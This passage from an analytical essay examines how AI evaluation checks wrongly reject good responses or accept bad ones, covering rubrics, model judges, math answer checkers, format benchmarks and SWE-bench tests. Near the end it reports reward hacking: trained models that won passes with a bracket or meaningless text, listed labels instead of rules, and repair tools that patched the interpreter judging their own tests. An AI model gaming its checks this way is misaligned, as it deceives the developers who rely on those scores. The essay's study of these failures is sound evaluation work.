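A contract has a default verdict for replies its author didn't foresee. Suppose the assistant answers the lamp question with "I can't find a purchase on 3 March. Could you check the date on your receipt?" This reply passes if the contract only lists forbidden content, but fails if the contract requires a return date.

The cost rule can help an author choose the default. If the staff believe that about 70% of unforeseen replies are fine, and a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, the default should be to reject. If the two errors are equally bad, it should be to accept. The author faces the same choice when a model judge declines to give a verdict. In *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, the author selects a strategy that determines the value of an abstention.

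While checking thirty cases from a model judge by hand, a researcher found one in which the query asked about one subject and the response discussed another. The judge's explanation described this as a failure to address the query, but the judge still passed the response because its guidelines covered only false claims about the query's subject, and the response made no claims about that subject. The researcher compared this troubling default to following the letter of a law but not its spirit, and argued that when a judge favors the letter, every measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

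That is right for this rule, which forbade too little, but it doesn't hold in general. With both kinds of error counted as shares of all responses,

measured failure rate = true failure rate − false passes + false fails

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad and a literal judge misses 40 of them, so it counts 60 failures. If the same rule also rejects 70 good replies because the date is in an unexpected format, the count rises to 130. The count is a lower bound on the number of bad replies only when the rule's false fails don't outnumber its false passes. Otherwise it is an upper bound.

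The two errors can also cancel out in the failure rate. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates. A rubric written by people requires the response to ask for the missing information, while a rubric written by a model checks the calculation. A judge that applies the model's rubric literally fails the response that asks and passes the one that assumes a rate. Both verdicts are wrong, but the judge still reports the correct failure rate of one in two.

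The argument about bounds also holds only if the judge applies the criteria literally, and judges often don't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with grading criteria, and reversed the criteria without changing the conversations or the responses. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict changed in only 17% of pairs with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but most would have to be faulty to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also saw a judge note that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then prefer that response for its better explanation. The judge broke the letter of the rule without helping the user, who still didn't have working code.

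### Which user the contract assumes

A clause such as "the advice is safe" is incomplete until someone specifies who the advice must be safe for. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends a moderate calorie deficit and three or four cardio sessions a week. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

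Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, started from this example and measured the effect. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions on health and personal finance that were modelled on Reddit posts and contained nothing about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each by 14 factors, including income and debt. OpenAI's o3 scored the responses for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each of these clients. The table gives the range of the three models' average scores.

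| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. If a contract required a score of at least 4, a typical response would pass for the generic user and fail for the most vulnerable one.

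Real users may reveal some of their circumstances when they ask, so in a second experiment the researchers added one, three or five facts to each question. They ranked the facts either by how relevant professionals considered them or by how likely regular users of language models said they were to disclose them. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the score without a profile. The two rankings gave similar results because they largely overlapped. In health, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

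No experts checked the judge's scores, and there were only three profiles per level for each theme. A judge that reads about somebody's debts may also mark advice down just because the profile mentions a risk. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, as Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge. The low scores in the first experiment show that the advice could hurt someone. They don't show that the models handled their information badly, since the models had no information about the user. A contract author who wants to prevent such harm could accept a reply that first asks about the user's health, but a contract demanding immediate advice would reject that reply.

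The assumed user also matters for less sensitive questions. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, a project at Ai2, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets and found that 76% were open-ended. Three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context for a good response. The researchers generated that context as questions and answers, such as whether a user who asks "Is coffee good for you?" has hypertension. Evaluators then compared responses from pairs of models in three settings: with no context shown, with context shown only to the evaluators, and with context shown to both the evaluators and the responding models. Five model judges evaluated each pair, and people supplied another 2,700 ratings on a smaller sample.

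When only the evaluators saw the context, agreement among the model judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Without context, the model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the responses were the same. The human evaluators still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%, and switched to GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when the responding models had also received the context. The model judges therefore clearly changed their standard, while people may have switched more because the responses were better adapted to the context than because their standard had changed.

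A contract that doesn't specify a user still has an implicit one. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses suited different groups. It rated them most suitable for Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings for 75 queries correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the finding on income is weak.

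### Who writes the clauses

A developer can ask a language model to write the rubric as well as apply it. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy using RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. To compare these rubrics with ones written by Gemini, the researchers had two people and Gemini each apply both kinds to a random sample of 100 pairs.

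| Evaluator | With human-written rubrics | With model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Random guessing would score 50%. People using the model's rubrics did much worse than Gemini using the human ones, so a better evaluator did not make up for worse clauses. With only 100 pairs, chance could move each figure by up to about 10 points, but the drops were 31 and 29 points. On the whole benchmark, seven language models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own.

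The model-written rubrics tended to miss requirements that the instruction only implied. When a user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into another database language, the human rubric required the response to admit that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required a particular software library that the user hadn't asked for. On safety questions, three methods that used Gemini 3 Flash to write and apply rubrics were right only 25% to 29% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With human rubrics, accuracy was about 90%. In one published example, the model's rubric rewarded carrying out an inappropriate request and penalised refusing it.

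These numbers probably overstate the loss on ordinary replies, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer or better formatted. "Correct" also means agreement with human preferences, which gives rubrics written by people an advantage. That is still the right test for a shop with human customers, although those customers might have different priorities from the nine annotators, who were domain practitioners and doctoral candidates.

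*RubricRAG* (2026) also found that human-written rubrics helped model judges more than model-written ones. When a model was shown the rubrics for similar queries, it wrote rubrics closer to the human ones. Another compromise is for a model to draft the clauses and a person to edit them. But the people who reviewed the model-written criteria in PROMPTEVALS added almost nothing. The lists may have been complete, or a missing clause may be hard to notice in a list that looks finished.

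### Are purely formal clauses neutral?

Arguably, only clauses about safety, tone or helpfulness contain value judgments. "The message has at most 60 words" and "the message is in English" don't seem to contain any. Code can check them the same way for every reply, and nobody's taste affects the verdict. If so, an author could avoid value judgments by writing only formal clauses.

Somebody has to choose the word limit and the language that the checks enforce. Sixty words are plenty for a return date, but if a customer cancels one of two memberships, the same limit may leave no room for the warning that the other will renew. A regular customer would be glad of the short message, but a new one might need the warning. Malaviya and colleagues list length, format and language among the things that depend on the user. The method of counting also favours some people. Written Chinese has no spaces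 between words, so a program that counts words by their spaces would pass almost any Chinese message, however long.

Whether the language clause gives the right result also depends on its purpose. Suppose a customer writes in French and the assistant answers her correctly in French. If the shop wants to serve her, the English-only clause produces a false fail. If the clause exists so that staff can read every message the shop sends, the rejection is correct, though the policy disadvantages the customer.

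The weight a contract gives to formal clauses can also determine which responses score highest. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded 24 essays by language models and six by students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays had the higher average total because they earned more points for formal features and organisation. The student essays had the highest or joint highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, although the graders agreed only weakly on those criteria. The study included too few essays and graders to show who writes better.

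Formal clauses are easy to check, which makes them attractive but is also a reason to be suspicious of them. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate individual criteria, and it classed 13.7% of the model-written criteria and 8.4% of the human-written ones as strict but unnecessary.

The claim that a contract is neutral is most plausible for a format that only a program reads, since no customer benefits from getting the data in something other than JSON. But even here, the author has to decide which answers the fields should allow. The shop's schema requires an end date, so the assistant can't honestly report a billing failure.

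## When does a contract reject a good response?

False fails, where a contract rejects a good response, have four main causes, and the shop's assistant could run into any of them.

| Cause of the false fail | What the customer asks | Good reply or action | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different surface form | The last day she can return the lamp | "The second of April" | A date in digits |
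| A requirement the task never stated | A list of ways to return the lamp | A list with two items | At least three items |
| An incomplete reference answer | Where she can return it | "At any post office, with the label in the box" | One of the two branches that the author listed |
| A valid route the author did not foresee | To cancel her membership | The assistant switches off automatic renewal, so the membership ends on 24 March | The status "cancelled" in the billing system |

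The right fix for a wrongful rejection depends on its cause. Better code can handle a date written in words, but if the contract requires a minimum of three items that isn't stated in the task, the author has to change the task or the clause. If the reference answers are incomplete, someone who knows the missing ones has to add them. Valid approaches the author didn't foresee are the hardest to deal with, because the author can't write test cases for them in advance and usually learns of them from a rejected response.

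### Equal answers in different forms

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence on surface form because the answers are short and people seldom disagree about whether two are equal. An answer checker compares a model's final answer with a stored reference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe this as extraction, normalisation and a test of equivalence. Suppose the question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the reference is "1/2", and the model's reasoning ends in "0.5".

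1. **Extraction.** The checker finds the final answer in the response. Developers usually tell the model to put it in a marked box, from which the code copies "0.5". Without the box, a cruder rule such as "take the last number" might work, but it would pick out 50 from "0.5, or 50%".
2. **Normalisation.** The checker removes differences in writing that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or "P =" in front of the answer. The two strings are still "0.5" and "1/2".
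3. **Equivalence testing.** A string comparison rejects the answer at this point. A checker that reads both strings as numbers calculates 1/2 − 0.5 = 0 and accepts it. Algebra works the same way: the difference between (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3 simplifies to zero.

Rounded decimals need a tolerance. If the reference is 1/3 and the model writes 0.333, the difference is about 0.0003, so the answer passes with a tolerance of 0.001 and fails with 0.0001.

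Small choices in these steps have large effects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of popular checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Another study in the survey found that the extraction step alone can change a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

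Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o supplied the verdicts that they treated as correct, and two people who labelled 1,000 examples agreed with it closely. The results use two standard measures:

precision = correct answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

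recall = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers

The false-fail rate is 1 minus recall. On mathematics, all three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall was lower, and lower still on a dataset of questions from physics, finance and other fields.

| Checker | How it compares answers | Recall on mathematics (average of four datasets) | Recall on other fields |
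|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | Mainly as strings | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | Parses formulas | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | Parses formulas | 93% | 47% |

Parsing formulas halves the false fails on mathematics, but it still misses some equal answers. In one example, the question asks for an angle, the reference is π/4, and the model answers 45°. These are equal only because the question is about an angle, which a checker can't determine from the answers alone. In another, the reference is the symbol for choosing 4 items out of n, and the model writes out the formula as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

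Recall also falls as models get stronger. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 92% for two reasoning models, clearly lower than for two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and easier to misjudge. A weak model's correct answers are mostly simple numbers, which any checker can match. A developer who tested a checker on last year's model may therefore overestimate its accuracy on this year's.

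### Why so many rejections can be wrong

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. They had a small reasoning model attempt more than 250,000 problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models re-examined these answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. They did not report a similar check of the answers that stayed rejected, so the true share could be higher.

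A figure of 38.5% may seem to contradict a recall above 90%, but the two have different denominators. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a checker with 93% recall rejects all the wrong ones. It also rejects 7% of the correct ones, which is 63 answers, so 63 of its 163 rejections are mistakes:

63 / (63 + 100) ≈ 39%

If a weaker model gets 300 answers right and 700 wrong, the same checker wrongly rejects 21 correct answers, which are only 3% of its 721 rejections. False fails therefore make up a growing share of recorded failures as models improve, even if the checker's recall stays the same. A team that reads ten of a weak model's failures may find nothing wrong with the contract, even though ten of a strong model's failures may include several good answers.

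Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven groups with 31 subtypes. The most common was natural language in the answer or the reference, such as when the reference is "any odd number of participants" and the model writes "odd". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as (−∞, −5) versus k < −5. The variety makes it impractical to write a rule for every case.

Some of the examples are borderline cases rather than clear false fails. In one, the reference answer is 1.27% and the model answers 1.3%. In another, the reference is 600/7 and the model answers 85.71. A teacher who asked for an exact value would reject the decimal, but another might accept it. The two language models had to answer yes or no in such cases, so the 38.5% figure depends partly on their judgments about how much precision a question requires.

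### What false fails do in training

During training, a false fail can remove the reward for a correct answer or even push the model away from it. Both of these studies trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and the program compares each attempt with the rest of the group. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

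Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and the checker accepts it. The average reward is 1/8, the correct attempt scores about +2.65, and each of the others scores about −0.38. If the checker rejects the correct attempt, all eight rewards are 0, so every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

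If two attempts are correct but the checker accepts only one, the other scores −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. The model then learns to avoid a correct answer. It may also learn to write answers in the form the checker accepts, which helps in training, but the checker still rejects correct answers in any other form.

Xu and colleagues found that a checker rejected many correct attempts when they trained two models on 5,000 hard problems. Early in training, the checker, Prime Verifier, found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems. Language models that re-examined the attempts found none for 35%, so the checker had rejected every correct attempt for the other 15%. By the end of training, about half of the problems had had at least one correct attempt rejected. These errors do the most harm on hard problems, where correct attempts are rare and rejecting one can remove the whole training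 signal.

### Strict and loose scoring of formatting instructions

Format instructions seem easier to check than mathematics because the instruction itself defines what counts as correct. IFEval, an English benchmark from 2023, established this kind of test with 25 types of instruction that code can verify, such as word limits and required keywords. It also introduced separate strict and loose scoring to deal with a common false fail. A model asked for a summary in under 50 words might write "Sure, here is your summary:" above a 48-word summary, and the extra line puts the response over the limit.

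*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two scores in a benchmark of 59 instruction types in Brazilian Portuguese. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks copies with the first line, the last line, or the heading and bold symbols removed, and counts an instruction as followed if any version passes.

The choice between strict and loose scoring can change which model looks better. On 200 single-turn prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed every instruction 73.5% of the time under strict scoring, the lowest of 18 models. Under loose scoring it reached 84%, ahead of five of the others. One reason for the difference is that it tends to put a heading above its text. When a prompt required the response to start with "Observando", the model wrote a heading that began with that word, and the strict check failed it because the first character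 was the heading symbol. Claude Haiku broke the start-word instruction this way on 13 prompts.

The strict verdict is correct if a program reads the first word of the raw text. But a person reading on a screen that displays headings properly never sees the symbol, so the first word they see is "Observando".

Loose scoring also creates false passes because it tests each instruction separately. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 100 words and no questions. The model writes 104 words, and the last line is an eight-word question. The full response meets the word count, and the copy without its last line has no question, so the response passes both checks. But the shortened copy has only 96 words, so no version follows both instructions. Requiring a single copy to pass every check would prevent this.

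Format checks can be wrong even when they are deterministic and objective. Bonás and colleagues audited 100 verdicts (47 rejections and 53 passes). One person judged each response without seeing the automatic verdict and disagreed with it in eight cases, all of them rejections of responses that should have passed.

- Five came from the check for bullet lists. The program that generated the prompts had also set a random minimum number of items, and the check enforced it although the prompt asked only for a list.
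- Two came from a ban on first-person pronouns. The Portuguese word "nos" can mean "us", but in these responses it was a contraction meaning "in the".
- One came from an instruction to use connectives such as "therefore". The response had enough of them, but some weren't on the check's list.

The bullet-list check breaks Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, and improving the model could fix the problem only by luck. The other two faults are in how the check handles Portuguese. Extending the list of connectives would be quite easy, but telling the two meanings of "nos" apart requires some analysis of the sentence.

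About 17% of the audited rejections were therefore wrong. The effect on the scores is much smaller because the models followed most instructions. Bonás and colleagues estimate that repairing the checks would raise strict accuracy by one or two percentage points for most models. They found no false passes, so they also conclude that their scores are lower bounds. That is likely but not certain, because if 5% of all passes were wrong, a sample of 53 would contain no false passes about 7% of the time.

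### Tests that require more than the task

When the response is a program, running it avoids many problems of surface form, but the tests may require something that the task never mentioned. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, a model has to change the code of open-source Python projects to address reported bugs and feature requests. The model never sees the tests, which come from the change that the project's developers originally made.

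Developers write such tests to confirm that their own change works, not to define what every good solution must do. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained after this review.

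The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team verified any fault they reported. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed count, given below, also includes faults in the problem descriptions.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
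|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions |
| Tests check features the task didn't request | 18.8% | The description covers one fault in a function, and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

A contract can reject a solution that its writer didn't foresee. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, was to make diagrams of a program show the data types that its author had declared. The tests import a new function by name, but a model can complete the task without creating that function, or by giving it another name. The tests then stop with an import error before they examine any diagram, so the contract rejects the program without testing whether it works. In the other example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three reported faults,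 but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were selected because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The 362 problems outside the audit may have faults too, but o3 regularly passed their tests, so those tests accept at least some good solutions. As in the arithmetic on rejected answers, faulty tasks are concentrated among a strong model's failures. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

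These false fails also favour models that have seen the answers. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task mentioned the version of Django in which that parameter appeared, a detail it had apparently learned in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. An equally capable model without that memory would have failed them, so the benchmark would have measured exposure to the original code as well as programming ability.

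OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

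One of the four categories, tests that check too little, lets incomplete solutions pass rather than causing false fails. It was the most common label on 4.1% of all tasks in the agents' review and on 9.4% in the engineers' review. Apart from those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark in both reviews has tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit requirements or mislead. That rate covers the whole public set, so it is more informative about the benchmark than the figure for SWE-bench Verified. It could still be too low, since nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select.

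Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, even though the agents' review leaves only 72.6% of the tasks sound. Deciding which tasks are broken takes judgment. A requirement missing from the description may be obvious from the surrounding code, so OpenAI gave its agents access to that code so they could distinguish ordinary ambiguity from a missing requirement. The agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases.

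### Looser matching and clearer tasks

The easiest remedy is to make the check ignore more differences, some of which never matter. In one configuration that Gupta and Joshi discuss, differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers that the checker was supposed to handle. A programmer could remove most of these failures with little risk of accepting a wrong answer.

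Other differences matter in some questions but not in others. "3,14" is a decimal number in much of Europe, but it could also be a list of two numbers. Order matters in a pair of coordinates but not in a list of an equation's solutions. One checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is reasonable for a measured distance but wrong for a count. An author should therefore set such rules for each question or type of question, which takes more work than writing a single rule for the whole contract.

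The developer can also put the requirement in the task. If the shop's program needs a date in digits, the prompt should ask for one, and the contract can then fairly reject "the second of April". This adds no extra step at run time, but the contract then also measures whether the model follows the format. A developer who wants to know only whether the model can work out the date would still do better to accept both forms.

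### Appeals to a second checker

A contract can also have code check every response first and send only the rejected ones to a language model. This takes less computation than having the model judge every response, and a model error can't fail a correct answer that the code has already accepted. But the model can only turn rejections into passes, so it can reduce false fails, but it can't correct the code's false passes and will add some of its own.

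Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face code checker with a small reasoning model they had not trained for the task. Average recall on mathematics rose from 93% to 96%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98%. A model trained with the combination as its reward averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the code checker alone. Training took 25.7% longer. On the broader science questions, where the code checker had missed more than half of the correct answers, a hybrid checker raised the final test score from 41.4% to 45.0%.

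Xu and colleagues trained a second checker, TinyV, on 159,000 examples of correct and incorrect rejections. It added only 6% overhead to training, probably because it gives a verdict without writing its reasoning. The table shows the results for the two models they trained.

| Model and reward | Hard-to-verify problems | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier alone | 58.6% | 49.5% |
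| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier alone | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

The two models' averages across all four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% and from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from the benchmark whose problems were chosen because their answers are hard to verify, and each model got slightly worse on one of the others. The training problems were also ones on which Prime Verifier had produced false fails, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical training set. On the other hand, Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks, and it may have failed correct answers from models that had learned to write more freely when trained with TinyV.

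The second checker needs to be quite accurate, because most of the responses it checks were rightly rejected. The small model that Huang and colleagues used recovered about half of the wrongly rejected answers, but only 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. In the shop's case, accepting a reply made sense only if it was at least 89% likely to be good, so the shop would lose money by using a second checker that performed like this model. The best trained checkers in the study reached 90%, just above the shop's threshold.

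In training, a second checker also gives the model something to exploit. One that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned judged a fixed set of answers better than it had before fine-tuning, but the model being trained learned to get passes from it with a single bracket or meaningless text. False passes also seem to be more harmful in training than false fails. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on code generation in which the two error rates always had the same sum. The model scored 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false fails, and 14.6 when most were false passes. Removing one false fail is therefore not worth adding one false pass, but removing ten may be.

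### Testing each assertion with another correct answer

Authors can find many false fails before they use a contract by checking whether equivalent correct answers would pass each assertion. For the lamp, they could write the date in several ways and run the check on each. A language model can supply more variants, as one did when Xu and colleagues needed extra training examples for TinyV, but someone has to confirm that each variant is still correct. Authors can find the hidden minimum in the bullet-list check the same way, because a two-item list is a correct answer to a prompt that asks only for a list.

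This takes more work with larger tasks. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and its 2024 review had missed many of them even with three engineers per problem. It makes sense to start with tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails, because false fails are most likely to turn up there. Language models can help with the search, but any new tests they write need checking too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models wrote extra tests to catch wrong code that had been passing, and 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

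Running each new test on the reference solution catches that kind of mistake, but it can't show that a test is too narrow. The original Pylint change passes the test that imports "get_annotation" because the same developers wrote both. An author needs a second correct solution to find such a test, preferably from someone who has read the task but hasn't seen the first solution.

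## When does a contract accept a bad response?

A contract accepts a bad response when its clauses cover only part of what makes a response good. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, illustrate this with a program that must sort a list of different numbers in ascending order. If the postcondition only requires the output to be as long as the input, it accepts a list in descending order. They call such a condition partial because it accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones, whereas a full postcondition accepts exactly the correct outputs.

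Here are the verdicts of three possible clauses when the input is 3, 1, 2.

| Output | Same length as the input | In ascending order | Same numbers as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2, 3, 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4, 5, 6 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1, 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The clauses on order and on numbers together make a full postcondition. They also make the length clause unnecessary, since a list that meets both must have the right length. None of the three clauses rejects a correctly sorted list, so adding them causes no false fails.

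Full postconditions are harder to write than this example suggests. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 language models to write pre- and postconditions from plain descriptions of programs, and no model got all 40 tasks right. Some wrong answers passed the researchers' own tests and were caught only when the researchers added automatically generated tests. Nobody could write a full postcondition for a helpful reply from the shop's assistant, so some bad replies will always meet the assistant's contract.

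### Adding clauses to a tool call

A model uses a program, for example to add an event to a calendar, by sending a tool call, usually a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested checks on such calls by fuzzing, which means generating many faulty inputs to see which ones get through. The calls were for scheduling events, sending emails or running searches, and each had a deliberate fault. Ray started with a check for only the required fields (the "keys") and added one clause at a time.

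| Clauses in the check | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 | 0.874 |
| … and the tool name is right | 374 | 0.748 |
| … and the argument values are right | 187 | 0.374 |
| … and there are no extra fields | 124 | 0.248 |
| … and no field appears twice | 62 | 0.124 |
| … and the output is exactly one JSON object (exact match) | 0 | 0 |

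The clause on argument values removes the most false passes. However, Ray used eight kinds of fault, and the number of false passes falls in steps of about one-eighth of 500, or three-eighths for argument values. The rates therefore seem to reflect an even mix of faults in the test, not how often a model makes each mistake. If a model nearly always picked the right tool but often got dates wrong, the clause on tool names would remove far fewer false passes than the table suggests.

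All 500 calls were wrong, so the table can't show how many good calls exact match rejects. A check that rejected everything would also score 0. Exact match would fail a correct call with "Here is the call:" in front of it, even if the program could easily remove those words. Ray warns that excessive strictness can increase false fails. Ray also found that jsonschema, an open-source validator, accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A false-pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many responses the check could parse and how many good ones it accepted.

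### Programs that pass their tests

A test suite for code is also a partial postcondition, since it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The SWE-bench tests that reject good solutions for lacking a particular function name can also accept bad ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' solution converts the password to text, but their test tries only a password that is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, although they would fail on a numeric password. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django case, where the tests check the patched function's direct output but never run the URL-processing code that depends on it.

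Several teams have measured how common such false passes are on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents and rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that 26.8% of passing patches failed new tests written to distinguish them from the reference solution. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 15.7%, but only for patches for 26 tasks whose tests were already known to be insufficient.

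Gupta and Joshi also cite a result that, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a repeated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. This is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show what share of passing patches are wrong. It is still relevant to training, where a model makes many attempts at each task and only one has to find a gap in the checks.

All the shares of passing patches depend on what counts as wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a patch that fails a new test may be a valid alternative to the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi mention a study of programs that passed the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but failed extended ones. Inspection showed that only about half were wrong. If the same were true of the patches that Yu and colleagues rejected, about 10% of passing patches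 would be bad instead of 20%. The true figure is probably higher than 10%, because Yu and colleagues took steps to loosen tests that were tied to one solution.

A contract can also accept a bad response because of a fault in the program that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an early audit of automatic repair tools, some of which were repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. The patched interpreter was also used to judge its own tests. A contract author should keep the check separate from anything the model can change.

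### Lenient judges

Model judges tend to err toward accepting bad responses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same set passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of the correct ones. Judges that apply rubrics show the same tendency. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%. On science criteria, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

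A lenient judge gives more undeserved credit to a weak model than to a strong one. Suppose a judge with the error rates from the mathematics study grades 1,000 answers. If 800 are correct, it passes about 670 correct answers and 67 wrong ones, so 9% of the passes are mistakes. If only 200 are correct, it passes about 168 correct answers and 269 wrong ones, so 62% of the passes are mistakes.

Not every model grader is this lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. A deterministic check can also be lenient if it tests a stand-in for what the author wants. In one set of logic puzzles, the model was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker only tested whether the rule labelled the examples correctly.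 Trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept bad responses or reject good ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is code or a model.

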